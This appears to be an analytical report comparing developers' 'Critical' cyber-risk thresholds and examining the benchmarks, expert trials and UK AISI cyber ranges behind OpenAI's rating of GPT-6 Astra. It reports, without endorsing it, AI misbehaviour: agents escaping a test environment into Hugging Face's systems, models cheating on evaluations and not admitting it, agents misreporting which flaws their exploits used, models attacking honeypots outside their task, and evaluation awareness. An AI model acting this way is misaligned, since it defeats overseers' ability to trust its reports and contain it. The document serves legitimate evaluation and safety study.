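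| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Expected harm from help to attackers | None named; attacks must be high-impact | None | Ability alone; release depends on remaining risk |
| Meta, High and Critical | Contribution to a catastrophic scenario | Typically protected organisations, popular software, victims of fraud | Automation for zero-days | Ability for High; Critical can also depend on whether safeguards would work |
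| Microsoft, Critical | Help to a novice or an expert | Major vulnerabilities; hardened targets for experts | None | Ability alone |
| Amazon | Help to a moderately skilled attacker | New, high-value vulnerabilities | Automated exploitation | Ability alone |
| EU code | Risk of enabling large-scale attacks | Includes critical infrastructure | None | Company sets tiers; remaining risk must be acceptable |

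The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the consensus it describes does not define how much help is "significant" or what counts as state-of-the-art security. Developers also haven't settled whether to worry more about one attacker who gains a great deal or many novices who each gain a little.

### One model under several definitions

Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days and produced a working remote exploit overnight for engineers without security training. On Linux, however, it could not exploit any of the network-reachable flaws it found.

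Anthropic's main policy had no cyber threshold, so these results did not lead to a cyber rating. The company still restricted access to the model, so it evidently saw some danger.

Under OpenAI's wording, Mythos Preview would be at least High, since it automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. Whether it would be Critical is harder to decide. The Next Web reports that the flaws were spread across every major operating system and browser, which is "many" by any ordinary reading, but the Linux result suggests that the model could find flaws much more widely than it could exploit them. OpenAI probably could not have ruled Critical out. Whether it would have said that the model met the threshold depends on how many of those systems the model could break.

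Google would need to estimate how much additional harm attackers could do with such a model. The overnight exploit suggests a steep fall in the cost of an attack, so the model could plausibly reach Cyber uplift level 1 even though it failed against some targets. Meta would ask, among other things, whether experts would have needed a month to find the same flaws. One of the flaws had remained in OpenBSD for 27 years, which suggests it was hard to find, although nobody knows how long a team looking for it would have taken. If Meta judged that the model could contribute to a catastrophe, it would rate the model High. A restricted release would count against a Critical rating, because limiting access is a way to contain the risk.

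Google's model card reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is no longer the company's newest model, was better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro. In the passage reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Google states that the model reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. This result doesn't show how OpenAI would have rated the model. A model could remove a bottleneck for attackers, and so be High at OpenAI, without adding enough expected harm to be critical at Google. Google's alert also differs from OpenAI's "cannot rule out" because Google designed it to warn of a level that a model may reach later.

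### Whether "critical" means the same thing

"Critical" does not mean the same thing at every developer. It is the upper of two levels at OpenAI but the only formal level for hacking at Google. Google's level works more like OpenAI's High, because both require safeguards before release but not during development. Meta's Critical is the nearest match to OpenAI's, since it too can restrict development, but Meta's rating can change with how the company plans to release the model. Microsoft's Critical could apply to a model that helps a novice attack software with few defences, which would not be enough for a Critical rating at OpenAI.

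Astra's Critical rating therefore does not establish that it is better at hacking than a model from a company that has never used the term "Critical". To compare the two, someone would have to test both on the same tasks with the same tools. Companies' own results are a poor substitute, even when the exercises are similar, because the Frontier Model Forum points out that developers have no standard for how much help to give a model during a test.

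## The tests behind the first Critical rating

OpenAI based Astra's rating on six automated benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and on longer trials in which its own experts watched the model attack real products. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with OpenAI's previous flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated as High for hacking.

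OpenAI dropped three older tests. Two of them, CVE-Bench and an internal set of capture-the-flag puzzles, had helped it decide whether to rate a model High. In these puzzles, the solver breaks into a prepared program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Both tests had become saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the results to tell them apart. OpenAI replaced the third, VulnLMP, with the newer benchmarks and the expert trials.

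OpenAI mentions no pass mark for the hacking tests, though it gives an indicative one for most of the biological tests in the same document. The rating therefore depended on the hacking results taken together.

### Writing exploits for known flaws

ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning a published flaw into a working exploit. Its 41 flaws are all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the JavaScript code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable source code, a short description of the problem, the patch that fixed it, and working copies of the program from before and after the fix. It has to work out how to trigger the flaw. An attacker targeting people who have not yet installed a patch would be in much the same position. V8 keeps most of its normal protections but runs outside the full browser, so a success corresponds only to the first stage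 of a browser attack, before the attacker escapes the sandbox.

The scoring uses 16 steps that software can verify, from reaching the faulty code, through gaining increasing control over the program's memory, to arbitrary code execution (running any instructions the attacker chooses). The model gets five attempts at each flaw. If any attempt achieves arbitrary code execution, the score for that flaw is 100%. Otherwise, the score is the number of different steps the model demonstrated across the five attempts, divided by 16. The benchmark score is the average over all the flaws.

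Suppose there were only two flaws. A model that ran its own code through one and demonstrated 8 of the 16 steps on the other would score 100% and 50%, for an average of 75%. A model that demonstrated 12 steps on each would also average 75%, without producing a working exploit.

Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. This means that for each flaw, the model produced a full exploit in at least one of its five attempts, though it may have failed in many of the others.

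OpenAI suspected that Astra had learned about some of these old flaws in training, and that this contamination had inflated the result. In one task, the model received the description and patch for a flaw from 2023 and failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different V8 flaw, from 2024, and used that one to break in. An outdated program contains all the flaws that people later found in it, so a model that remembers them has several ways in. This ability is useful against unpatched machines, but the Critical threshold concerns hardened systems, where patches have closed those routes.

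OpenAI therefore built a replacement set of 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra achieved arbitrary code execution much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while generating far less text. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release, gives Astra's score as 39.0% and treats the gap between that and 100% as a measure of how misleading the first result is.

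That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of contamination, because the two scores seem to measure different things. The 100% counts the best of five attempts. The 39.0% is presumably the share of individual attempts that succeeded, since 39% of 20 flaws is not a whole number. A model with a 39% chance on each attempt at any flaw would succeed on about 92% of the flaws within five tries. The real figure would be lower, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the harder flaws. Contamination may well explain part of the gap, but the two scores can't show how much.

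While working on the replacement set, Astra also found two zero-days in V8 and used them in an exploit chain. This is better evidence for a Critical rating than the score, because the exploit condition requires a model to find unknown flaws and nobody had told Astra about these two.

ExploitGym covers a wider range of software and has stricter scoring. Of its 869 challenges, 502 involve ordinary programs written in C or C++, 181 V8, and 186 the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It gets no credit unless it builds an exploit and uses it on a remote copy of the program to retrieve a secret generated for that run. A second AI agent then checks that the exploit used the intended flaw, a requirement that would have disqualified Astra's shortcut in ExploitBench.

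According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, Astra scored 42.4%, or roughly 370 challenges. OpenAI reports that Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol, particularly when the models had to keep their work short. OpenAI used an updated version of the benchmark that keeps the test environment offline, partly to make it harder for a model to escape. In July 2026, agents taking ExploitGym had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

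### Finding flaws, with and without source code

SEC-bench Pro tests discovery. The version OpenAI used has 183 confirmed flaws in V8 and SpiderMonkey, the equivalent part of Firefox. The model has to produce a proof-of-concept. To check whether the model has found the right flaw, the benchmark's grading program runs the proof-of-concept on the vulnerable version, a version with the target flaw patched, and the latest release.

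OpenAI concluded that this method could not trace the cause of a failure accurately enough, which limited how far anyone could trust the scores. It added an agent that reads the record of the model's work and checks whether repairing the faulty files stops the proof of concept from working. It also reported the improvement to the benchmark's maintainer.

SRE-Bench gives the model only a compiled program, the form in which most commercial software reaches users, and the model must work out how it operates without the source code. The benchmark's makers created its 262 programs from 19 privately written originals by varying such things as the compiler settings and the protections against analysis. Because the originals are private, Astra should not have seen them in training. A program counts as solved only if the model meets all six of its objectives.

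Given four tries at each of 262 programs, Astra solved 99.2% (about 260) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7% (about 180). Astra used about a quarter as much text as Sol. The test is narrower than one with 262 unrelated programs, because it includes on average 14 versions of each original. Analysing a program is also only preparation for an attack. Still, the result suggests that keeping source code secret would do little to protect a product against a model like Astra.

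Sandbox Bench is an internal test with 22 challenges, each using software like that in OpenAI's own systems. The model receives the source code and has to break in through a flaw and retrieve a protected piece of text. All but one of the flaws are zero-days. Astra succeeded on 10 of the 22 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. Astra broke four of the five runtimes (programs that run other code), five of the 14 parsers (programs that read files in particular formats) and one of the three proxies (programs that control a network's outgoing traffic).

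OpenAI states that its security does not depend on this software, because other barriers surround it. For example, it keeps the runtimes inside containers and hardened virtual machines, which are simulated computers isolated from the real one. OpenAI built the test to learn which first layers of defence need strengthening. Sandbox Bench therefore shows that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in various programs, but it is weaker evidence that Astra can do so in hardened ones.

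### The expert-led trials

OpenAI relied on its own security experts for evidence about hardened products. Researchers who use AI agents to look for flaws usually direct the work. They choose a part of the program they know well, ask the agent to develop their ideas, and stop it from spending days on a dead end. Success under those conditions is weak evidence of what the model could do for someone without that knowledge, so OpenAI let its experts supervise Astra but not steer it.

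Each trial began with a prompt stating the goal. Astra had the target's source code, working copies of the software, web access and a few common research tools, such as debuggers, which let a user pause a running program and inspect it. Astra ran in the standard version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so the result did not depend on software specially built for attacks. It ran at the "Ultra" level of reasoning effort and could use up to 64 sub-agents to work on parts of the problem in parallel.

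The target in the first trial was a widely used browser. Astra found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, and after 29 hours it had a working exploit chain that ran code outside the sandbox.

This was the copy of the browser that turned out to lack some protections, and their absence had evidently made the attack easier. When the experts asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official release, which had those protections, it succeeded after another 12 hours.

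The request to adapt the exploit may mean the work was not fully autonomous, but the help seems too slight to change the result. The experts had worked out that the first copy of the browser was unrepresentative, and Astra had not. An attacker working alone would have learned this as soon as the exploit failed on a real copy, and OpenAI does not report giving any advice on how to adapt it.

The 41 hours understate the amount of work involved. If all 64 sub-agents had run the whole time, they would have worked about 2,600 hours in total, although the true figure was probably lower. OpenAI does not give the cost of the trial, so it's unclear whether a lone attacker could have afforded it.

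The second trial was on the kernel of an operating system in a hardened configuration. Within 12 hours, Astra had found several unknown vulnerabilities in the latest source code and built a working exploit that took it from an ordinary user's account to root, the account with full control of the machine. OpenAI said in its announcement of the rating that Astra had combined multiple flaws into a chain, but said in the system card two days later that Astra had used one vulnerability to complete the exploit. The discrepancy matters a little, because a system that can be compromised through a single flaw has fewer effective defenses.

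If the browser and operating-system exploits both worked on the same computer, an attacker could go from a web page to full control of the machine. OpenAI has not named either product, so outsiders can't tell whether they would. It withheld the names, the configurations and the workings of the exploits because some users might not have patched their systems. After the trials, OpenAI had Astra write reports and patches, and passed the findings to the software's maintainers.

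### Which condition the evidence addresses

OpenAI ran the expert-led trials to assess whether Astra could develop zero-day exploits for hardened targets by itself, which is the exploit condition of the Critical threshold. Neither trial tested the attack condition, because Astra had no organisation's network to cross, no defenders to avoid and no task beyond taking control of the machine. OpenAI's benchmarks do not cover these parts of an attack either, although Irregular, the outside tester, ran longer exercises with several stages. The rating did not require OpenAI to establish both conditions, so it does not show that Astra can conduct a whole campaign against a defended organisation.

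The evidence for the exploit condition is strong on most points. Astra worked with almost no human help, the flaws were new, and the exploits ran on a released browser and a hardened kernel. The evidence is weaker on whether Astra can exploit "many" targets. OpenAI says it ran several trials on targets "including" these two products, but does not say how many products it tried or how often Astra failed. Sandbox Bench adds ten successes, though on software that OpenAI regards as a first layer of defence.

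OpenAI therefore had to infer that a model able to break two very well-defended products could break many others. The inference is reasonable because browsers and operating-system kernels are different kinds of software, and skilled attackers and defenders have studied both for years. The inference is weaker for equipment that a tester cannot easily copy and run, such as an industrial controller, because Astra could test attacks on working copies of both products.

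### GPT-6 Cyber and the Linux run

OpenAI published further evidence in November 2026 with GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised security research. It also rated this model Critical. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* notes that the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was rated High.

The largest test, which OpenAI describes in *A thousand fewer paths to root*, was a search for flaws in the Linux kernel. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes the stages of the search. The kernel has more than 40 million lines of code, and a first group of agents picked out the 7% or so that matters for security and can be reached by a user with few privileges. A second group examined this code and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. Other agents tried to trigger each one on an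 isolated virtual machine, and in 30 hours they reproduced 1,724.

Agents then tried to write exploits for the most promising flaws, on machines with the standard protections of a common version of Linux switched on. They produced 1,169 working exploits that gave an ordinary user full control. Some exploits used the same flaw, so OpenAI grouped them and counted 948 distinct vulnerabilities. The agents concentrated on the flaws that looked most useful, so dividing 948 by 1,724 does not give a success rate.

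According to NDTV, 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown. The others were presumably already known but unpatched in the version OpenAI tested. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited 166 using the same system. Since the surrounding software was the same, most of the increase should come from the change of model.

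The run cost about $1.2 million in computing, or roughly $1,280 per exploit. That average gives some idea of how much a working exploit costs, which the Astra trials left open, but an attacker could not simply spend $1,280 and get one. OpenAI spread the cost of the search over hundreds of successes, and its engineers had already built the system that ran it. However, an attacker who needed only one exploit could stop searching much sooner.

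The agents' reports of success were not fully reliable. In an early run they claimed 200 exploits that gave full control, but human reviewers found that 20 used a different zero-day from the one the agent was supposed to use. Those 20 would still work for an attacker, but in a test the mistake is serious because it produces a false record of which flaws are dangerous. OpenAI tightened the instructions and added an independent check. Its researchers also reviewed every exploit and patch before sending anything to the kernel's maintainers.

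The Linux run shows how much a capable model can find in one product, but it provides little evidence on whether the model can break many different ones. The Firefox results broaden the evidence somewhat. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in the browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that several generations of frontier models had already helped to harden the browser by then. However, the 81 findings are flaws, not working exploits.

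Help Net Security reports that, in controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models combined flaws to escape isolated virtual environments and run code on the host computers. This result is also relevant to OpenAI's confidence in the barriers around its runtimes, although these environments may not have been the hardened virtual machines that OpenAI meant when it described Sandbox Bench. OpenAI has since used the findings to patch software and tighten network restrictions.

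GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber and 42.4% for Astra. Some of its lead over Astra may come from refusing fewer tasks, since a refusal lowers a model's score without showing that it lacks the ability. On RemoteExploitBench, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks and failed only one, while Astra refused them all. In that test, Astra ran with Daybreak Blue access, which gives approved defenders fewer restrictions. OpenAI's published ExploitBench results for Astra reflect the same level of access.

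On a test of finding weaknesses in websites, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the known flaws (its recall), compared with 32% for Astra. Missed flaws would matter less to an attacker, who might need only one, than to a defender, who would need to find as many as possible.

OpenAI also used ExploitGym to test whether models stay within their assigned task, by setting up "honeypots", tempting targets outside that task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the honeypots in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark, while Astra never did. In a similar test, GPT-6 Cyber left a forbidden service alone 99.93% of the time without special instructions and every time with them. These results measure behavior, so they do not affect a rating based on ability.

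### Later Critical models

On 17 November 2026 OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card*, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI determined that both models meet the Critical threshold for hacking (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports new results on flaws in V8 and Chrome that became public between June and August. GPT-6.2 Astra achieved arbitrary code execution in 53.5% of attempts, GPT-6.2 Sol in 50.5% and the original Astra in 31.5%. The original Astra's figure is lower than the 39.0% that noze gave in September. OpenAI may have changed the set of flaws or the test conditions, so it is safer to compare the November figures with one another than with September's.

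Contamination may also have raised the newer models' scores. The flaws had been public for about three to five months when OpenAI released GPT-6.2, so descriptions of them could have entered its training data. If they did not, GPT-6.2 Sol's result is more striking than GPT-6.2 Astra's, because Sol scored nearly as high and costs a quarter as much for the same amount of text.

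## How far the tests can be trusted

OpenAI ran most of the tests behind Astra's rating itself, on products it has not named. How far the rating can be trusted depends on whether there is evidence that the scores predict what a model could do to real systems, and whether someone other than the developer can check them. Most of the outside evidence on Astra's hacking ability comes from Irregular, a security company that tested the model with OpenAI, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities.

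### Irregular's tests of Astra

Irregular's largest set of tests uses real phones, routers, databases and other software. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that the model gets a fixed starting position, such as control of an ordinary app on a phone, and a goal, such as copying a private file. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look. The model succeeds only if it recovers a hidden piece of text that it can't reach until the attack works.

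Nobody knows the solution to a challenge beforehand, or even whether there is one, so its difficulty is an estimate. Irregular bases the estimate on such things as the programming language, how closely researchers have already studied the code, and the strength of the protections. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The success rates by predicted difficulty were:

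| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

There were only seven Elite challenges. A model that could solve a third of such challenges would still fail all seven about 6% of the time, so a score of zero is weak evidence of a firm limit. The predicted difficulty levels also matched the results poorly. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular warns that a single prediction can be wrong and that ability is best judged across the whole set, so the total of 86 against 34 is more reliable than any conclusion drawn from one difficulty level.

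Some of the 86 successes used known flaws rather than zero-days. In some challenges, the model is given an old version of the software with a known flaw and has to work out an attack. Others use current software, in which the model has to find a new flaw. Astra found several zero-days during the tests. In the latest release of a widely used open-source database, it found a memory error that would let anyone with network access to the server run commands on it. On an up-to-date phone, it found that an app with permission only to read text messages could also change or delete them.

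CyScenarioBench has ten longer operations, in which the model has to plan, choose between routes and recover from failures. Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, compared with 27% for Sol, and completed nine of the ten operations at least once. On Irregular's 22 shorter tasks, Astra succeeded every time at attacking simulated networks and at finding and exploiting flaws. It succeeded in only 52% of attempts at evasion (avoiding detection), compared with 51% for Sol. Astra is apparently hardly stealthier than Sol, despite being much better at writing exploits, and stealth matters when the target organisation is watching its network.

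### Whether the findings on hardened targets conflict

Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target, but OpenAI observed Astra break a hardened browser and a hardened operating-system kernel. If both meant the same thing by "hardened", the rating would be in doubt, because the exploit condition requires success against hardened systems.

The browser tests are the easiest to compare. In Irregular's test, Astra found a flaw in the part of a common browser that runs JavaScript and used it to run its own code. However, Irregular had switched off the sandbox and did not count the browser as fully hardened. OpenAI reports that in its test Astra escaped the sandbox of an official browser release, which is a harder target.

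Irregular has not defined the term, so it is unclear what it did count. If the term includes an ordinary, fully updated browser with the sandbox on, then Astra failed in Irregular's tests at something it did in OpenAI's. The different test conditions could explain this. OpenAI gave Astra 41 hours and web access, while Irregular, according to OpenAI, tested without access to the public internet. Irregular has not published its time or token limits for the Astra tests.

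"Fully hardened" may instead mean something more demanding, such as a current phone that the attacker must take over by sending a text message, without any action by the owner. FrontierCyber includes challenges like this. Such an attack also resembles the only example OpenAI has given of an attack on a hardened platform, which appeared in the 2023 version of its framework. No published result shows Astra succeeding at this kind of attack.

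The two findings probably don't conflict, because OpenAI seems to use "hardened" for a current product with its standard protections on, while Irregular seems to reserve "fully hardened" for something stronger. On OpenAI's reading, the more usual one, the evidence meets the requirement of "hardened". The evidence for "many" is weaker. OpenAI has shown Astra getting through several layers of defence in two products. Irregular has shown it finding serious flaws in a wider range of products, but the cases it describes involve fewer layers. Nobody has published evidence of Astra getting through several layers across that wider range, so the rating depends on a fairly generous reading of the exploit condition.

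### A simulated company network

The attack condition requires a different kind of test, in which the model has to work its way through a whole network. Testers can do this safely on a cyber range, which is a simulated network. AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a company's network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

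AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten runs, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten.

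Ten runs give only a rough idea of how often a model would succeed. If a model succeeds in six of ten runs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83% (the 95% Wilson interval). For three in ten, the range is about 11% to 60%. These ranges overlap so much that the number of completed runs alone can't show that the later version was better. The average number of steps completed is more informative, because a run that fails at step 30 raises the average more than one that fails at step 5.

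The uncertainty would matter less to an attacker who can keep trying. A model with a 31% chance on each independent attempt has about an 84% chance of succeeding at least once in five. In the range, the extra attempts require only more computing. A real company might notice the first attempt and shut the attacker out.

The range is also easier to attack because it has no active defenders, lacks defensive tools that real networks often have, and does not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms. The model starts with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but that the test could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

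### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research sections, signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and automated protection on its machines. The model had to recover the scrambled form of the research administrator's password.

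AISI planted no route to that goal. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route either, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

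GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated fault in the computing equipment cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true rate of at least about 76% by the same statistical method, so the main doubt is now about the network rather than luck. More runs on the same network can't settle that doubt. A mistake in a router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the company and reach protected servers without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's description of this as "a position of assumed compromise", although the models still had no passwords. AISI plans to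 test future models from both outside and inside the network.

The network also lacked some common protections. AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it did not work well in the simulation. The machines did not have patches issued since September, and nobody was watching for intruders.

Even so, Zero Energy is the closest public test of the attack condition. The models received a goal but no plan, and they reached it by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. AISI had not seen such behaviour in its earlier ranges, and it fits "novel strategies" better than following a known method would. Whether the target was "hardened" is again debatable, because AISI applies the word to a network with out-of-date patches and a major Windows protection turned off. OpenAI rated Astra three months before this result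 and so could not have relied on it, but the result makes the rating more plausible.

AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. This is a reasonable description of the models' ability, since better tools or a larger budget might have improved the results. But the findings don't set a lower limit on how often the models would succeed against real companies, because the router mistake and the missing protections made this network easier to attack than AISI intended.

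Peter Haigh, a senior NCSC official, thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves. But he warns that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

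### What defenders change

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) gives some idea of how much defenders matter. Researchers tested AI attackers in several simulated networks, then added AI defenders. The attackers succeeded in 41% to 100% of cases without defenders, depending on the network, and in 0% to 55% with them. In one scenario, a defending agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 contained the attack in 48 minutes, before the attacker had compromised any of the 15 machines. In another, the attacker took about three times as long and compromised 45% fewer machines.

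In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab reports that the models it tested could alter their malicious code to get past a machine's protections, but left warning signs under pressure from defenders. The models' results also varied widely from run to run, and they struggled with long sequences of steps after the initial break-in.

Both studies came out before Astra, which overcame at least the problem of long sequences in Zero Energy, so neither can show how Astra would do against defenders. But they suggest that a score from an undefended range could greatly overstate how well a model would do against a defended network, and Astra's flat result on evasion gives no reason to think Astra is an exception.

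### How fast ability is growing

AISI also estimates how quickly models are improving, using a set of small hacking tasks. It measures the length of each task by how long a human expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

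In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models doubled every eight months, or grew about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time, measured from late 2024, to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI does not know whether they mark a new, faster trend or a single jump.

The estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one model, since leaving one out moves the figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The evaluator METR's results on a separate but related set of software tasks imply a similar figure of 4.2 months. The tests are weakest at the top of the scale, where only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so they can't show how much further its ability extends.

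The rate also depends on how much computing AISI allows. For the 4.7-month estimate, AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that with 50 million tokens, the trend for the past year's models is about 60% steeper and the horizon of the best models rises from roughly 2 hours to 14. The longest task was 12 hours when AISI described the set in its earlier post, so the 14-hour figure probably extends the trend beyond any task the models attempted.

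AISI warns that the estimate does not indicate when a model will reach any given threshold, or how well it would do against defended systems. The tasks are self-contained puzzles, so a model could get much faster at them without getting better at moving through a defended network.

### What makes scores too high

Contamination inflates scores as a measure of discovery, and ExploitBench shows that it can also hide differences between models. According to noze, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on the old flaws, not far behind Astra's 100%. On the newer flaws it scored 11.5%, while Astra scored 39.0%, more than three times as high. The two sets were scored differently, which probably explains part of the change in the gap.

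Testers can avoid contamination by using current software, but such tests soon go out of date as flaws become public and software makers patch them. Irregular therefore advises against comparing one model's June results with another's September results, even on the same version of FrontierCyber.

Unrealistic targets have a similar effect. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (2025), a review of 19 research papers on AI hacking, cautions that capture-the-flag puzzles may not represent how professionals test real systems. The solver of a puzzle knows that someone has built in a solution. In *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), the British government's science department (DSIT) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also write that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real-world performance.

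A model can also reach the answer in a way the testers did not intend. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes models that searched the internet for solutions or probed the grading software for leaked answers. Every model AISI examined tried to cheat. Attempts occurred in 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview, the lowest rate, and 14.1% for GPT-5.4, the highest, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat.

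AISI staff read the records of runs to keep such successes out of published scores. They can't rely on asking the model, because models did not reliably admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. It is also hard to decide what counts as a success in a hacking test, because a model that breaks into the grading software has shown some hacking skill without solving the task.

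### What makes scores too low

Small token budgets are the most obvious reason a test can understate what a model can do. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no completions. In research with Irregular, AISI found that such limits used to matter little because older models got stuck early and extra computing did not help. Newer models keep making progress, so the same limit now hides more of their ability. About 8% of AISI's small hacking tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

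An attacker could use more time and computing power than a tester did. OpenAI allowed for this in its expert-led trials by running Astra for many hours with dozens of sub-agents, so those trials are a better guide to the upper end of the model's ability than a benchmark with a fixed limit.

Refusals also lower scores, as they did for Astra on RemoteExploitBench. To avoid this, AISI switches off developers' filters against hacking when it tests a model.

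A model's test results can depend as much on what the tester provides as on the model's ability. XBOW, a company that sells automated attack testing, tried Mythos Preview with a team of ten experts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the model did worse without a running copy of the target than without the source code, even when the flaw was entirely in the code. Many other flaws appear only in a system's configuration or in how its parts interact. A test that supplies only source code can therefore understate a model's ability.

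These errors can't be combined into a single correction. The published results are more likely to understate than overstate what Astra can do to software in a laboratory, because the strongest evidence is working exploits for new flaws, which contamination can't explain. Results from undefended ranges are more likely to overstate its chances of success against a guarded organisation.

### Models that recognise a test

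A model may work out that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. AISI had taken measures to prevent this.

A model can work out hidden details of a test from small clues. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, each question had five candidate proteins, exactly one of which worked, and the model was not supposed to know how many did. OpenAI found that some versions of the model in development had inferred the number from a label in the test software containing "single_true".

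Evaluation awareness is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. A working exploit demonstrates ability even if the model detected that it was being tested, but Astra's perfect record of leaving honeypots alone would be less reassuring if the model had recognised them as honeypots. A model might also deliberately underperform without its testers noticing.

### Who does the checking

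Testers often have little time. AISI had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra to test on the Zero Energy range from 10 to 13 November, according to Diario TI, and the range had taken five months to build. AISI warns that as developers release models faster, outside testers may struggle to do the checks needed for a reliable result. It cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as an example of how much cheating can distort a result.

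Irregular has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with developers. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* describes the company as a "trusted partner" to OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which use its tests. That is a reason for caution. However, Irregular did publish a finding that fits poorly with the Critical rating, and OpenAI repeated it in the system card. A tester under OpenAI's control would probably have left it out.

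AISI has government backing and more freedom to publish unwelcome results, as it did in September with its findings on Astra's unauthorized attacks in simulations. It still needs developers' cooperation to test a model before release or with its filters off.

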